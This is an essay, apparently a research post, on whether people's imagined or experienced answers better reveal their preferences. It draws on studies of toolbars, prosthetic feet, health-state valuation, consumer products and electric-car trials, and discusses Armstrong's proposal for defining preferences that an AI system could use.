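No study seems to have asked people both conceptual and experiential questions about the same outcomes and then repeated both. The closest is probably *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020). Seven people walked on an artificial foot whose stiffness changed between walks, while prosthetists, the specialists who fit such feet, watched from the side. The wearers tried each of 13 stiffness levels three times, in random order. After every walk, the wearer and the prosthetists separately indicated whether they wanted the foot stiffer or softer.

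The wearers were much more consistent than the prosthetists. When the foot was 5.6% stiffer than a typical wearer's ideal, the wearer asked for a softer one 84% of the time. The prosthetists needed a difference of 23% to be that consistent. They also preferred a stiffness 26% higher on average than the wearers did.

This suggests that feeling an option gives more consistent answers than observing it, but it isn't a clean test of imagination. The prosthetists were judging someone else's foot, and may have considered long-term health as well as comfort. One said some changes were too small to see. A fairer comparison would have the same wearers judge videos of themselves, or descriptions of each foot, before walking on it.

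### What one wrong answer does

Hui and Boutilier's procedure halves the range with each answer and never goes back, so inconsistency can be costly. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. Six of the ten possible ranges take three questions to reach and four take four, so the chance of getting through without a mistake is

0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.70

About 30% of the utilities will therefore be wrong, or roughly five of the sixteen toolbars. At a 20% error rate, 53% of the utilities will be wrong.

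The harm a mistake does depends on when it happens. Ana's real utility for a partly right word is 0.75, and silence is worth 0.4 to her. The table shows the utility her answers lead to if she makes one mistake and answers everything else correctly, and what the program then does with a guess that has a 60% chance of being partly right.

| Ana's mistake | Final range | Program's decision |
|---|---|---|
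| None | 0.7 to 0.8 | Shows the guess |
| At SG(0.5) | 0.4 to 0.5 | Stays silent |
| At SG(0.7) | 0.6 to 0.7 | Stays silent |
| At SG(0.8) | 0.8 to 0.9 | Shows the guess |

A mistake on the first question causes the largest error in the final utility, but it's also the least likely mistake, because SG(0.5) is furthest from her real value. If people make errors mostly when the two options are close in value, as in the kidney studies, most wrong utilities will be off by only about 0.1.

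Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per question from 10% to 2.8%, and the share of wrong utilities from 30% to about 9%. Three conceptual sessions of 30 minutes would take an hour and a half, less than the two hours of Hui and Boutilier's experiential session. The third round is needed only for questions where the first two answers differ, which happens 18% of the time, so the total could be nearer 65 minutes. The rounds would have to be far enough apart that people don't just remember what they said.

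The program can catch a single mistake with fewer questions by repeating only the one or two that set the ends of the final range. After Ana's mistake at SG(0.5), all her later answers narrow the range toward 0.5, the false limit that the mistake created, so 0.5 is still one end of the final range. The same happens after any single mistake. If Ana answers a repeated question differently this time, the program can ask it once more and go back if necessary.

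Choosing each question based on earlier answers can backfire when those answers are unreliable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. When the simulated people made errors mainly when choosing between options they valued almost equally, the better of two adaptive programs still learned their preferences faster than a program that asked questions at random. When their priorities changed drastically partway through and there were many features to consider, the adaptive programs did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they relied on outdated answers.

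### What repetition can't fix

Averaging repeated answers reduces random error, but not a mistake that a person makes every time. If Ana always imagines that fixing word endings is more tedious than it is, the average of a hundred answers from her would still be wrong.

Let b be this constant misprediction, s the typical random error of one measurement, and n the number of measurements. The typical error of their average is then

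√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose s is 0.15 for both methods and trying an option removes the misprediction completely. One experiential measurement then has a typical error of 0.15. Three conceptual measurements have a typical error of 0.13 if b is 0.1, and 0.22 if b is 0.2. The two methods are equally accurate when b is about 0.12. It is unknown whether people mispredict the value of a toolbar by more or less than that. If experiential answers are also less noisy, as results from the artificial-foot study tentatively suggest, a smaller misprediction would be enough to justify the extra time.

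### Noise or a change of mind?

So far a changed answer has counted as an error, but sometimes people change their answers because they have learned something. Ingraham and colleagues found that people new to the exoskeleton wanted stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and that people who already knew such devices wanted more than the newcomers did. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) suggests using such findings to decide how often a device needs retuning. Averaging a newcomer's first and last settings would give assistance that is too strong for her as a beginner and too weak as she gains experience.

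Answers can also differ because the circumstances have changed. Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, found that six of seven people preferred a softer artificial foot at their natural walking speed than at faster or slower speeds. If the speed weren't recorded, their preferences could look inconsistent. Likewise, a writer may want word suggestions in an email but dislike them in a poem.

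Ratings can also drift steadily because people are getting used to the task rather than learning about the option. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, healthy people generally rated the last exoskeleton walk they tried as more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever walk it was, because they were getting used to the machine. Similarly, if a participant rates a toolbar higher late in a long session than she did early on, she may only have got used to the task.

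Three answers on different days can help separate noise from a lasting change. Some people will switch between the first and second days, either from A to B or from B to A. If each person has a fixed tendency to pick A or B, half of those who switched should return to their first answer on the third day, however strong or weak their tendencies are. If many more than half stay with their second answer, some have probably changed their minds. The test works only for a group, not for one person. The kidney studies had enough sessions to run it.

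Keswani and colleagues looked for change in another way, by estimating from each session how much weight a person gave to each feature of the patients. The estimates agreed less the further apart two sessions were, which pure noise wouldn't produce, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Such estimates also exaggerate change. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions of the same person disagreed on about 20% of all possible pairs of patients, but models fitted to an imaginary person who followed one fixed rule disagreed on 11%. More than half of the apparent change would therefore have shown up even if nobody had changed.

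Some of the most consistent people in the later study relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues note that these people could have worked out what they cared about, or they could have been tired and wanted to finish. An assistant should trust the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. For a font toolbar, that could be as simple as showing someone her two conflicting answers and asking which one the program should follow.

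## When the two methods disagree, which answer is closer to what people want?

Someone who sees that her two answers conflict can pick one, but she may pick the wrong one. Consistent answers can also be wrong, for example if Ana always overestimates how tedious it is to fix word endings. We need something to check an answer against before we can call it wrong.

### What would make an answer right?

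Suppose Ana uses program A for a month and program B for another. Researchers could message her at random moments and ask how she feels. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, describe this method and a less intrusive one, in which people go through the previous day episode by episode and recall how they felt. Economists object that people don't have to give anything up when they make these ratings, so it is unclear whether one person's 6 out of 10 means the same as another's.

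The researchers could also ask Ana for a verdict at the end of each month, or watch which program she keeps, but a verdict depends on memory, and people often keep a program out of habit. The last candidate is her considered judgement, meaning what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them over. This is probably closest to what most people mean by "what she really wants", but researchers can't measure it directly, and someone has to decide which facts are relevant.

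These standards can disagree even if researchers measure each one perfectly. Suppose an exact word gives Ana 2 points of satisfaction, a wrong word −2 and a partly right word 0.6. Program A gives her seven exact words and three wrong ones, for a total of 8 points, while program B gives her ten partly right words, for a total of 6, so A is better moment by moment. But memory gives extra weight to the worst moment and the end, as the colonoscopy patients showed. If Ana judges each program by the average of those two moments, A scores 0 when the last word is exact and −2 when it is wrong. B scores 0.6, so she prefers B.

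An experiential query asks people to judge something right after they use it. If the standard is also a judgment made after use, the experiential method will score better almost by definition. Comparing both kinds of answers with people's feelings or later choices is more informative.

### Can people predict what they will enjoy?

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people to predict how much they would like something after having it every day for a week. The main study used plain yogurt and short pieces of music, and a pilot study used ice cream. Most often, people predicted that they would like it less by the end, even when they came to like it more or dislike it less. Some people's liking rose and others' fell, and the changes people predicted had little or no correlation with the actual changes.

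This finding is usually taken as evidence against imagination, but it is also a reason to be cautious about short trials. If people can't tell how their liking will change over a week, they won't find out by using a program for ten words. Still, tastes were fairly stable overall, so how much someone likes a thing at first is a useful guide to how much they will like it later.

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that many bad predictions come from comparing options. People usually choose with several options in front of them (joint evaluation), but then live with one and seldom think about the others (single evaluation). So a difference that looks large in a comparison may hardly matter afterwards.

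In their first study, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems. Some students saw all four possible results and rated, from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. The others each saw only one result.

| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four | Happiness when seeing only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

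The students who compared thought that 240 sales would feel far better than 80. Among those who saw one number, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The difference between selling nothing and selling something mattered to both groups. Hsee and Zhang argue that this happens because people can tell whether a single result is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. The effect disappeared when the result was a professor's grade for the book, because students know what a B is worth without seeing an A beside it.

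All of this was imaginary, so another study used a real experience. Students in China recalled either a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some students chose between the two, and 65% of them took the failure and the bigger chocolate. Other students got one combination without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to 4, those with the failure and the bigger chocolate rated their experience −0.71 on average, and those with the success and the smaller chocolate rated theirs 2.41. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

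Hsee and Zhang asked another group to choose for other students and told them to pick whatever would make those students happiest. Again, 65% picked the failure and the big chocolate. This suggests that the earlier choosers didn't simply want more chocolate, whatever it did to their mood.

### Imagining one thing at a time

Imagination worked well when people weren't comparing options. Most surprisingly, students who got a single combination predicted their feelings almost exactly, with average predictions of −0.65 and 2.52, just before eating the chocolate or recalling the event. In a further study, people who imagined reading one list of pleasant or unpleasant words also gave answers close to those of people who really read it.

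Trying the options first didn't prevent the mistake, either. In a later experiment, people sampled a fairly loud noise with a picture of a cute baby and a slightly softer noise with a picture of an ugly adult, then chose between them. Most preferred the softer noise, but people were happier with the louder noise and the baby picture.

Hui and Boutilier cite Hsee and Zhang's paper as a reason to doubt hypothetical questions, but the paper is at least as much of a problem for their own experiential queries, which also end in a comparison. Someone who has just tried a program that is right 7 times in 10 may clearly prefer one that is right 8 times in 10, but a month later, with only one of them installed, she might not notice which one it is.

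Whether that makes her preference a mistake depends on the standard. If only feelings count, the difference between 7 and 8 is worth little. If she wants to get her writing done, the extra correct word saves time even if she doesn't notice it, and the comparison helps her see this. Similarly, a poet may reasonably want 240 readers rather than 80 without expecting to be happier.

The evidence for the bias itself is also mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the studies with 824 people in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021). The poetry result was replicated, but the result of the word-list study, which involved a real task, was not. People who compared the lists didn't consistently overestimate the difference between 10 words and 25. They did not repeat the chocolate study, which has the most striking result and is the most relevant to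 choosing between products.

### More features before use, fewer after

*Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) compared people's product preferences before and after use more directly. It found that before using a product, people care more about what it can do, and after using it, they care more about how easy it is to use. They therefore tend to choose products that are too complicated for their satisfaction.

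In one study, 66% of people preferred the model with the most features, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006). In a later study, where people used virtual video players, 56% preferred a simpler model. These percentages come from separate studies, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. CBS News reported that the participants were undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190. Students are probably better than most people with complicated gadgets, so the effect could be larger for the general public.

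Hamilton and Thompson had participants use two virtual music players, one with more songs and one that was easier to operate. Most preferred the easier one. Two weeks later, the same people read descriptions of the two players and preferred the one with more songs (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *Direct and indirect product experiences*, 2007). Hamilton said the researchers had expected more evidence of learning.

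So trying the players didn't permanently correct the participants' preferences, but it seems to have changed what they were thinking about at the time. The choice they made after the trial is probably the better guide to which player suits them in use, but a description predicts what people later choose in a shop better than a trial does. A company that wants to sell one music player should therefore ask people to choose from descriptions, while a company that wants its customers to come back should ask them after a trial.

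When people first did an exercise about how they would achieve a goal, reading descriptions of the players led to the same preferences as using them. Hamilton and Thompson also found that the difference between reading and using was smaller when people chose for somebody else. A trial gives people, among other things, a reason to think about practical details, and they can sometimes get that without the trial.

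### A bag on a screen and a bag in the hand

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Accounting for Discrepancies between Online and Offline Product Evaluations* (Dzyabura, Jagabathula and Muller, 2018), in which people rated 20 messenger bags on a five-point scale from "definitely not buy" to "definitely buy", once on a computer and once in a room with the real bags. The first 122 people used the screen first, and another 40 handled the bags first. Participants were entered in a draw for a bag that matched their answers, which gave them a reason to be honest. The table shows how many points each feature added to the average rating.

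| Feature | Screen first: on screen | Screen first: in the hand | Hand first: in the hand | Hand first: on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large instead of small | 0.27 | −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Strap pad | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Water bottle pocket | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Padded laptop compartment | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

For these bags, a trial is clearly a better guide to what people want than a description. People wanted the large bag when choosing on the screen, but switched to the small one when they saw the large one in person. Those who had already handled the bags kept preferring the small one when they moved to the screen, so they seem to have learned something about the size that they hadn't learned from the listed measurements.

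The strap pad and the bottle pocket counted for more when people judged bags on a screen, even among those who had just handled the bags, so lack of information can't be the main reason for the difference. Dzyabura and colleagues suggest that a list draws attention to small features that are easy to overlook on a real bag. In that case, the answers people give while handling the bags may be the worse ones, because someone who carries water every day will miss the pocket whether or not she noticed it during the study.

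In the earlier calculation, three imagined answers were as accurate as one from experience if people mispredicted by about 0.12. We can put the bag ratings on the same scale by giving the best possible bag 1 and the worst 0. Making the bag large instead of small then raises its rating by 0.08 when people see it on a screen and lowers it by 0.11 when they handle it, a difference of 0.19. The two methods differ by 0.14 for the laptop compartment, but by only about 0.05 for the strap pad and 0.06 for the bottle pocket. If the ratings from handling are right and random error is as large as in the earlier calculation, it is worth letting people handle the bags to find out what they want in size and laptop protection, but not in pockets.

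The researchers treat the ratings people gave after handling the bags as the accurate ones because they want to predict purchases in shops. That is reasonable for a manufacturer, but the study didn't test which ratings better match what people want after using a bag for a month. In-person ratings are also more expensive to collect. Market research firms quoted $100–150 per person, compared with $2–3 online. The researchers therefore recommend having a small group do both tasks and using their answers to correct those of a large online group. In a test with 67 other people, this improved predictions of which real bags they chose by up to 25%.

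McCabe and Nowlis (2003), in *The Effect of Examining Actual Products or Product Descriptions on Consumer Preference*, found that being able to touch products made people more likely to prefer those whose material matters, such as clothing and carpets, but didn't have this effect for every kind of product.

### Why people trust experience too much

*Product Experience Is Seductive* (Hoch, 2002) argues that people learn less from using products than they think. The paper is a marketing professor's essay that brings together many experimental results. People distrust advertisements because they know somebody wants to persuade them, but they question their own experience less because nobody seems to be persuading them. Experience is also vivid and easy to remember.

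Hoch argues that most experience is open to several interpretations and that people notice only one. If Ana's first ten words with a program go badly, the program may be poor, or she may have typed unusual words. She can't tell which from the trial, because she can't see how another program would have done with the same words. Hoch cites research showing that once one brand is ahead, people interpret ambiguous information about the next feature in its favour. A trial that contains almost no information can therefore make someone more certain of what she already thought.

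Hoch complains that people judge experiences without asking "compared to what", while Hsee and Zhang think people compare too much. Both can be right, because they address different questions. Ana needs to compare the programs to find out which is faster or makes fewer mistakes, but the comparison may mislead her about whether she will enjoy having one of them on her phone.

Hoch's other objection, that people come to like what they have, is more serious for anyone who wants to use a later verdict as the standard. He cites Gilbert and Ebert's finding that people were more satisfied with choices they couldn't change, although beforehand they had preferred to be able to change them. In the chocolate study, students who chose to recall a failure and get the big chocolate were somewhat happier with that option than students who were assigned it (0.09 versus −0.71). They may have been justifying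 their choice, but students who chose to recall a failure may also have minded it less to begin with.

If Ana would be content with program A after a year of using A, and with program B after a year of using B, asking her afterwards just confirms whichever program she was given. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning the programs to many people and comparing how satisfied the two groups are. Equal satisfaction would mean that, by this standard, the choice doesn't much matter. But this result applies to the average user, and Ana may differ from the average.

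### Should patients or the public value illness?

Health economists have argued about this question for decades, and they have far more data than software designers do. Health services compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year with an illness counts as less. These values usually come from members of the public, who imagine the illness. *A scoping review to create a framework* found that 25 questionnaires for particular conditions used values from the public and 13 used values from patients.

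Supporters of public values argue that the public pays for health care, and that people without the illness have no personal stake in whether its utility is high or low. Supporters of patient values reply that patients know what the illness is like. In most studies, patients give their own health higher utilities than the public does.

Using patients' utilities instead of the public's can, oddly, make curing patients seem less valuable. Suppose the public gives an illness a utility of 0.6 and patients give it 0.8. Using the patients' figure halves the value of curing someone who would otherwise have the illness for ten years, from 4 quality-adjusted life years to 2. It also raises the value of keeping that person alive for ten years without a cure, from 6 to 8.

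A recent comparison found a much smaller gap. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, Carlisle, Kowalski and colleagues (2025) asked 70 members of the public and 72 thyroid cancer survivors to value ten descriptions of the disease and its treatment. The survivors' utilities were 0.044 higher after adjusting for age, sex and income, which means that members of the public would give up about five more months out of ten years to avoid the cancer than survivors would. The researchers had planned for 94 people per group but stopped early because an interim analysis showed a significant difference. Stopping for this reason tends to exaggerate effects.

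The gap may have been small because the survivors were also imagining much of what they valued. The descriptions included monitoring the tumour without treatment and destroying it with heat, but 83% of the survivors with available medical records had had their whole thyroid removed. Carlisle and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis of 30 time trade-off studies, which found no difference between patients and the public when both valued written descriptions. Patients gave higher values only when they valued their own health. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a review with a similar overall pattern, although patients in that review gave lower values than the public in time trade-off studies.

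Having been ill in general doesn't seem to change people's answers much. Their answers depend more on whether they live in the particular condition, or perhaps just on whether they are asked about their own life instead of a written description. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, think most of the reported differences between patients and the general population come from the measuring methods.

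### What patients learn, and what they get used to

Brazier and colleagues give several reasons why patients value their own condition more highly than the public does. The descriptions of the condition are poor, so the public may be valuing something else. The public also tends to imagine the shock of becoming ill, such as going blind, rather than the years that follow. Patients learn new skills, take up different activities and change their priorities. They may also come to interpret words differently, as when one man with a spinal cord injury answered a question about walking as if it were about getting around in his wheelchair.

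Some of these reasons favour the patients' answers. If the public has misunderstood the illness or overlooked people's ability to cope, its answer contains a factual mistake. Lowered expectations are harder to judge. Someone who says her health is good "for my age" or "compared with the others on the ward" may be sincere and still have a strong claim to treatment.

Patients' values are higher than the public's for some health problems and lower for others. A study compared ratings from 3,376 patients with eight conditions with those from 2,997 members of the public. Problems with mobility and pain lowered the patients' ratings less than the public expected, but anxiety and depression lowered them more. Anxiety and depression also had the largest effect when about 45,000 people in Sweden and 120,000 in China were surveyed about their own health. People seem to get used to walking badly more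 easily than to being depressed. Healthy people who imagine both overestimate the effect of walking badly and underestimate the effect of depression, so no single correction would fix their answers.

Surveys also often miss the people who could tell us about the worst conditions. In the Swedish survey, about 46 of 46,169 people (0.1%) had the most severe level of mobility problems. Some very ill people can't complete a questionnaire, and those who have coped worst may be the least willing to, so the values come mostly from people who have adapted. A software company that surveys its long-term users has the same problem, because the people who couldn't stand the program have already left.

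Even valuing one's own health is partly hypothetical. In the time trade-off, a man who has had arthritis for twenty years has to imagine full health, which may be as hard for him as imagining arthritis is for somebody healthy. He also has to imagine living for ten years in exactly the same health and then dying.

Brazier and colleagues discuss a compromise in which members of the public learn what patients say about living with a condition before valuing it. This seems right to me in principle, if the information covers patients who coped badly as well as those who coped well.

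 It keeps the decision with the people who pay while removing their factual mistakes. It doesn't settle how much weight lowered expectations should get.

### When nobody can try it first

People cannot try some outcomes in advance, such as surgery, a serious accident or old age. The best substitute is often the testimony of people who have experienced them, subject to the reservations above about who is left to ask. If nobody has experienced an outcome, hypothetical questions are the only option.

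Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* treats hypothetical questions as more than a substitute for experience. Armstrong wants to define a person's preferences in a way an AI system could use, and he starts by observing that people have few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea isn't thinking about politics or music, but would have an answer if a friend asked about them. Armstrong counts those answers as preferences too.

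In his formal version, a person uses a simple mental model of the world to judge one set of situations, X, against another, Y. The judgement J(X, Y) is positive if X is better and negative if it is worse, and its size shows how strongly the person feels. Swapping the two reverses the sign, so J(Y, X) = −J(X, Y). A hypothetical is any short event that would make the person form such a judgement, such as a question, an email or something on television. The person's preferences are the set of judgements that all possible hypotheticals would produce.

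Each event must be short and the first in its period, perhaps a week. Armstrong wants something close to the person's unprepared reaction, because an AI system that could lead people through long conversations might change their values instead of discovering them. Taken literally, this rules out the halving procedure, because only the answer to the first of its 54 questions would be unprepared, and asking one a week would take about a year. Armstrong's AI system would therefore estimate most of the reactions without asking.

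Ordinary questions are "zero-step" hypotheticals in this scheme. A "one-step" hypothetical raises something new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong expects the answers to contradict one another, depending on wording and timing, and leaves reconciling them for later.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that a person may prefer an apple today and an orange tomorrow, which seems to break the rule about swapping. The reply was that such preferences depend on circumstances, so the situations need fuller descriptions. The commenter answered that if people overlook such conditions in a case this simple, they will overlook others that matter more. Another reader suspected that people might answer the Neanderthal question at random and then defend the answer to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that this isn't a concern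 if nobody asks most of the questions. But that makes the estimates hard to check, since a person can give an unprepared reaction to a question only once.

The proposal looks weak for predictions of enjoyment. The students who chose for others had a clear goal, to make them happy, and their first reaction was wrong by that standard. An AI system that treated such reactions as final would repeat the mistake and often choose the bigger chocolate.

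The case for relying on imagination is much stronger when what matters isn't how people feel. In one of Armstrong's examples, a woman holds a false belief about which of her friends are sleeping together. A person who values honesty may judge this worse than her knowing the truth, even if she never finds out. She could live happily with the false belief for years without discovering what is wrong with it, so only someone considering the situation from outside can object to it.

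### Matching the method to the outcome

Whether to trust the imagined answer or the experienced one therefore depends on what kind of outcome it is.

| Kind of outcome | Example | Better guide |
|---|---|---|
| Felt directly and often | Whether suggestions distract Ana | A trial, judging each program on its own |
| Useful but easy to overlook | A bottle pocket | A list of features, checked against daily habits |
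| Changes as people get used to it | A new keyboard layout | Long use, including the views of people who gave up |
| Rare or invisible in use | Uploading private text | A clear description |
| Irreversible or dangerous | Surgery | A hypothetical question, after hearing from people who have lived with the result |
| A matter of principle | Being deceived without knowing it | A hypothetical question and time to think |

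Most real products belong in several rows, so a single yes-or-no preference between two programs mixes answers that deserve different amounts of trust.

The font toolbar belongs mainly in the first row because it's harmless, people would use it often, and its effects are easy to feel. So it's plausible that, as Hui and Boutilier believe, the utilities people gave after use were closer to their true preferences, at least for the effort of scanning icons and fixing styles. This is less plausible for small differences between toolbars, which people noticed while trying them in pairs but might not notice at their own desks.

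## Can a short trial give most of the benefit at less cost?

Answers given after use are probably worth having for something like the font toolbar, but getting them for all sixteen outcomes could take more than five hours. Hui and Boutilier tested two compromises. In Primed, people trained with the toolbar and then answered only conceptual queries. In Primed+, people had the same training, answered five experiential queries, and answered the rest by imagination. The nine people in Primed took 30 minutes on average and the eight in Primed+ took 60, because each experiential query added about six minutes.

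Both procedures were easier to run than the two pure ones. The researchers had less to explain, and participants found the questions easier to understand than the conceptual group had. Nobody seemed tired. People in the Primed+ group also used their first five answers as reference points for later ones. These are again impressions, not measurements. Purely conceptual sessions also averaged 30 minutes, so the practice seems to have taken about as long as the explanations it replaced.

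### Was a little experience worse than none?

The primed group mostly gave the toolbars lower utilities than the conceptual group did, whereas the experiential group mostly gave them higher ones. So the training seems to have moved people away from the answers that full experience produces. If those answers are right, a researcher who stopped after the training would have collected worse data, even though the participants would have been more comfortable. That would fit Hoch's argument that people learn less from using a product than they think.

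Hui and Boutilier suggest that people in a short session have time to discover that searching through icons is tiresome, but not to feel how the saved clicks add up. People then learn the benefit as well over the five experiential queries, which have a hundred tasks between them.

This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the result was known. If the Primed utilities had fallen between the conceptual and experiential ones, that would also have looked like evidence that practice helps.

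The explanation also doesn't fit the utility scale very well. Searching lowers satisfaction most on long toolbars, and the worst outcome, which is fixed at 0, is a long toolbar. Suppose someone imagines the satisfaction scores in the second column of this table, and the training then teaches her that each icon she has to look at lowers her satisfaction by half a point.

| Toolbar | Imagined satisfaction | Utility | Satisfaction after training | Utility |
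|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect icon (best) | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Ten icons, one of them perfect | 8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.55 |
| One useless icon | 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| Ten useless icons (worst) | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Learning how burdensome searching is should therefore lower the utility of long toolbars and raise that of short ones. Hui and Boutilier say only that the Primed averages were generally lower. A general fall is easier to explain if the training first taught people about a benefit, by making the single perfect icon seem better than they had imagined, because most other toolbars would then be further from the top of the scale.

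### How close did Primed+ come?

Hui and Boutilier write in their introduction that one of the mixed procedures, Primed+, is "a good approximation to the experiential approach". Their evidence is a chart of t scores in which the general pattern for Primed+ comes closer to that of the experiential group.

The researchers compared each mixed group with the conceptual group, but never compared Primed+ directly with the experiential group. Both mixed groups differed from the conceptual group on the T² test (p < 0.01 for Primed and p < 0.05 for Primed+), but the test has the same weaknesses here as in the main comparison. No single outcome differed significantly in either comparison.

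The chart also makes the two groups look more alike than they may be, because both sets of t scores use the same 13 people from the conceptual group. If those 13 happened to dislike a particular toolbar, it would score high in both comparisons. With eight people in each of the other groups, this alone would tend to produce a correlation of 8/21, or about 0.38, even if the method made no difference at all. (It can't explain why the Primed group scored lower, since a shared comparison group pushes all the scores in the same direction.)

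A direct comparison between two groups of eight wouldn't have settled much. Even if the groups had identical averages for a toolbar, the true difference could still be about as large as the standard deviation between people. Showing that this difference is less than half that size would take about 70 people per group. It is fairly certain that Primed+ saves time, but we don't yet know whether it gives nearly the same answers as the experiential method.

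### Practising the question

A training session can teach people how to answer this kind of question and what the options are like. Valuation surveys often teach only the first. Devlin, Mukuria and colleagues (2022) describe the "wheelchair example", a warm-up at the start of a standard health valuation interview. The interviewer uses life in a wheelchair to explain the time trade-off before asking about other health states, but respondents don't have to sit in a wheelchair.

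More practice of this kind doesn't necessarily improve the answers. In *Learning Effects in Time Trade-Off Based Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, 3,773 Americans each valued 12 imagined health states in random order. Their values became more extreme as they went on. For states that people considered worse than death, the average fell by 0.21 over the sequence, several times the gap between thyroid cancer survivors and the public. The study concludes that this makes the values less valid and reliable overall.

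Environmental economists have had more encouraging results with contingent valuation, a method that asks what people would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner river. In one common version, people say yes or no to a first price, then to a higher or lower one, much like the first two steps of the halving procedure. The first price tends to influence the second answer. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, gave people repeated practice with the format and found that this influence disappeared. Their results fit the idea that people discover their preferences through repetition better than the idea that people know them from the start or build consistent answers on an arbitrary first number.

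*A comparison of responses to single and repeated discrete choice questions* found nearly the opposite. People's first answers in a series matched the answers of people who were asked only one question, in a format that gave them no reason to misstate what they wanted. Later answers depended on the costs people had seen in earlier questions. People may have been answering a little strategically, comparing each price with the previous ones, or treating a high price as a sign of high value. *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation* (Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2018) used a survey about paying extra for renewable energy in Chile to develop ways to separate values that people discover from values shaped by the previous price. Researchers who use early answers as reference points need a check like this, because reference points can distort later answers as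 well as anchor them usefully.

The closest parallel to Primed+ is an experiment with real money. Bjornstad, Cummings and Osborne (1997), in *A Learning Design for Reducing Hypothetical Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, had people vote in both real and hypothetical referendums about donating to a public good. This experience eliminated hypothetical bias (the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay) for two public goods.

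That is better evidence than Hui and Boutilier have, because the researchers could check the hypothetical answers against real payments. But people mainly learn from a real vote how it feels to pay, which is much the same whatever the money is for. They may learn less about the other eleven toolbars from trying five.

### Five minutes or three months in an electric car

Studies of electric cars are a better test of whether trying a product improves people's answers to hypothetical questions about it. Their trials last from a few minutes to several months.

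Roberson and Helveston (2020), in *Electric vehicle adoption*, asked 6,518 people at a Washington car show how seriously they would consider a plug-in car, before and after a three-to-five-minute ride. On average, the ride made them more interested. Yet the vast majority couldn't answer basic questions about refuelling the car or about government subsidies for buying one.

*The impact of learning and short term experience on preferences* (2021) gave people in Ireland a few minutes' experience of an electric car along with written information. Afterwards, they were willing to pay significantly more for a longer battery range and a larger car. Because they got both, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

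A longer trial had a different effect. Skippon, Kinnear and colleagues (2016), in *How experience of use influences mass-market drivers' willingness*, randomly assigned 393 British drivers to borrow either an electric car or a similar diesel car for about 36 hours. The drivers rated the electric car higher for acceleration, smoothness, comfort and enjoyment. The researchers had predicted that driving an electric car would make people more willing to consider owning one, but the drivers became less willing.

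The likely reason is the battery. The manufacturer claimed a range of over 100 miles, but the car went only 44 miles at a steady 75 miles an hour and took about 12 hours to recharge at home. Before and after the loan, the researchers asked whether people would consider electric cars with ranges from 50 to 250 miles. As in the Primed procedure, people used one short experience to judge options they hadn't tried.

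Willingness also fell among people who had driven the diesel. For a main household car, the fall was larger in the electric group at every range, and the difference was significant at 150 miles. Without the diesel group, the researchers would have attributed the whole decline to the electric car. The car-show result therefore calls for caution, because it compares people's ratings before and after the ride.

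Jensen, Cherchi and Mabit (2013), in *On the stability of preferences and attitudes*, studied people's choices before and after they had an electric car for three months. According to slides by Cherchi, preferences changed significantly for half of the features. The weight people gave each extra 100 km of range rose from 0.78 to 1.62. The scale, which measures how random people's answers are, didn't change significantly, so the higher weight wasn't just a result of more consistent answers.

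These studies used different cars and questions, so they can't show exactly how preferences develop over time. But they suggest that Hui and Boutilier's "costs first" explanation isn't a general rule. People notice an electric car's smooth acceleration within minutes, but experience the nuisance of charging only after a day or more. With the toolbar, they may notice the nuisance first. A short trial can therefore make people too enthusiastic or too harsh, depending on which features they notice early.

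Chance can have a similar effect. Ert, Raz and Heiman (2016), in *(Poor) Seeing is Believing*, let people try lotteries after reading the exact odds. Trying them made those with rare bad outcomes more attractive and those with rare big prizes less attractive. The researchers also found that giving prospective customers free samples of an apartment database reduced sales. Most listings in the database are useless to any one person, but one might be the home they are looking for.

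People in the lottery study had a full description as well as a trial, so the result suggests that combining the two doesn't guarantee that people will use the description to correct for what the trial left out.

### Which questions deserve a trial?

An experiential query takes about eleven times as long as a conceptual one, so it is most worthwhile when it improves more than one answer. People should try the best and worst toolbars first, because these two are part of every gamble and misjudging either distorts all the other utilities.

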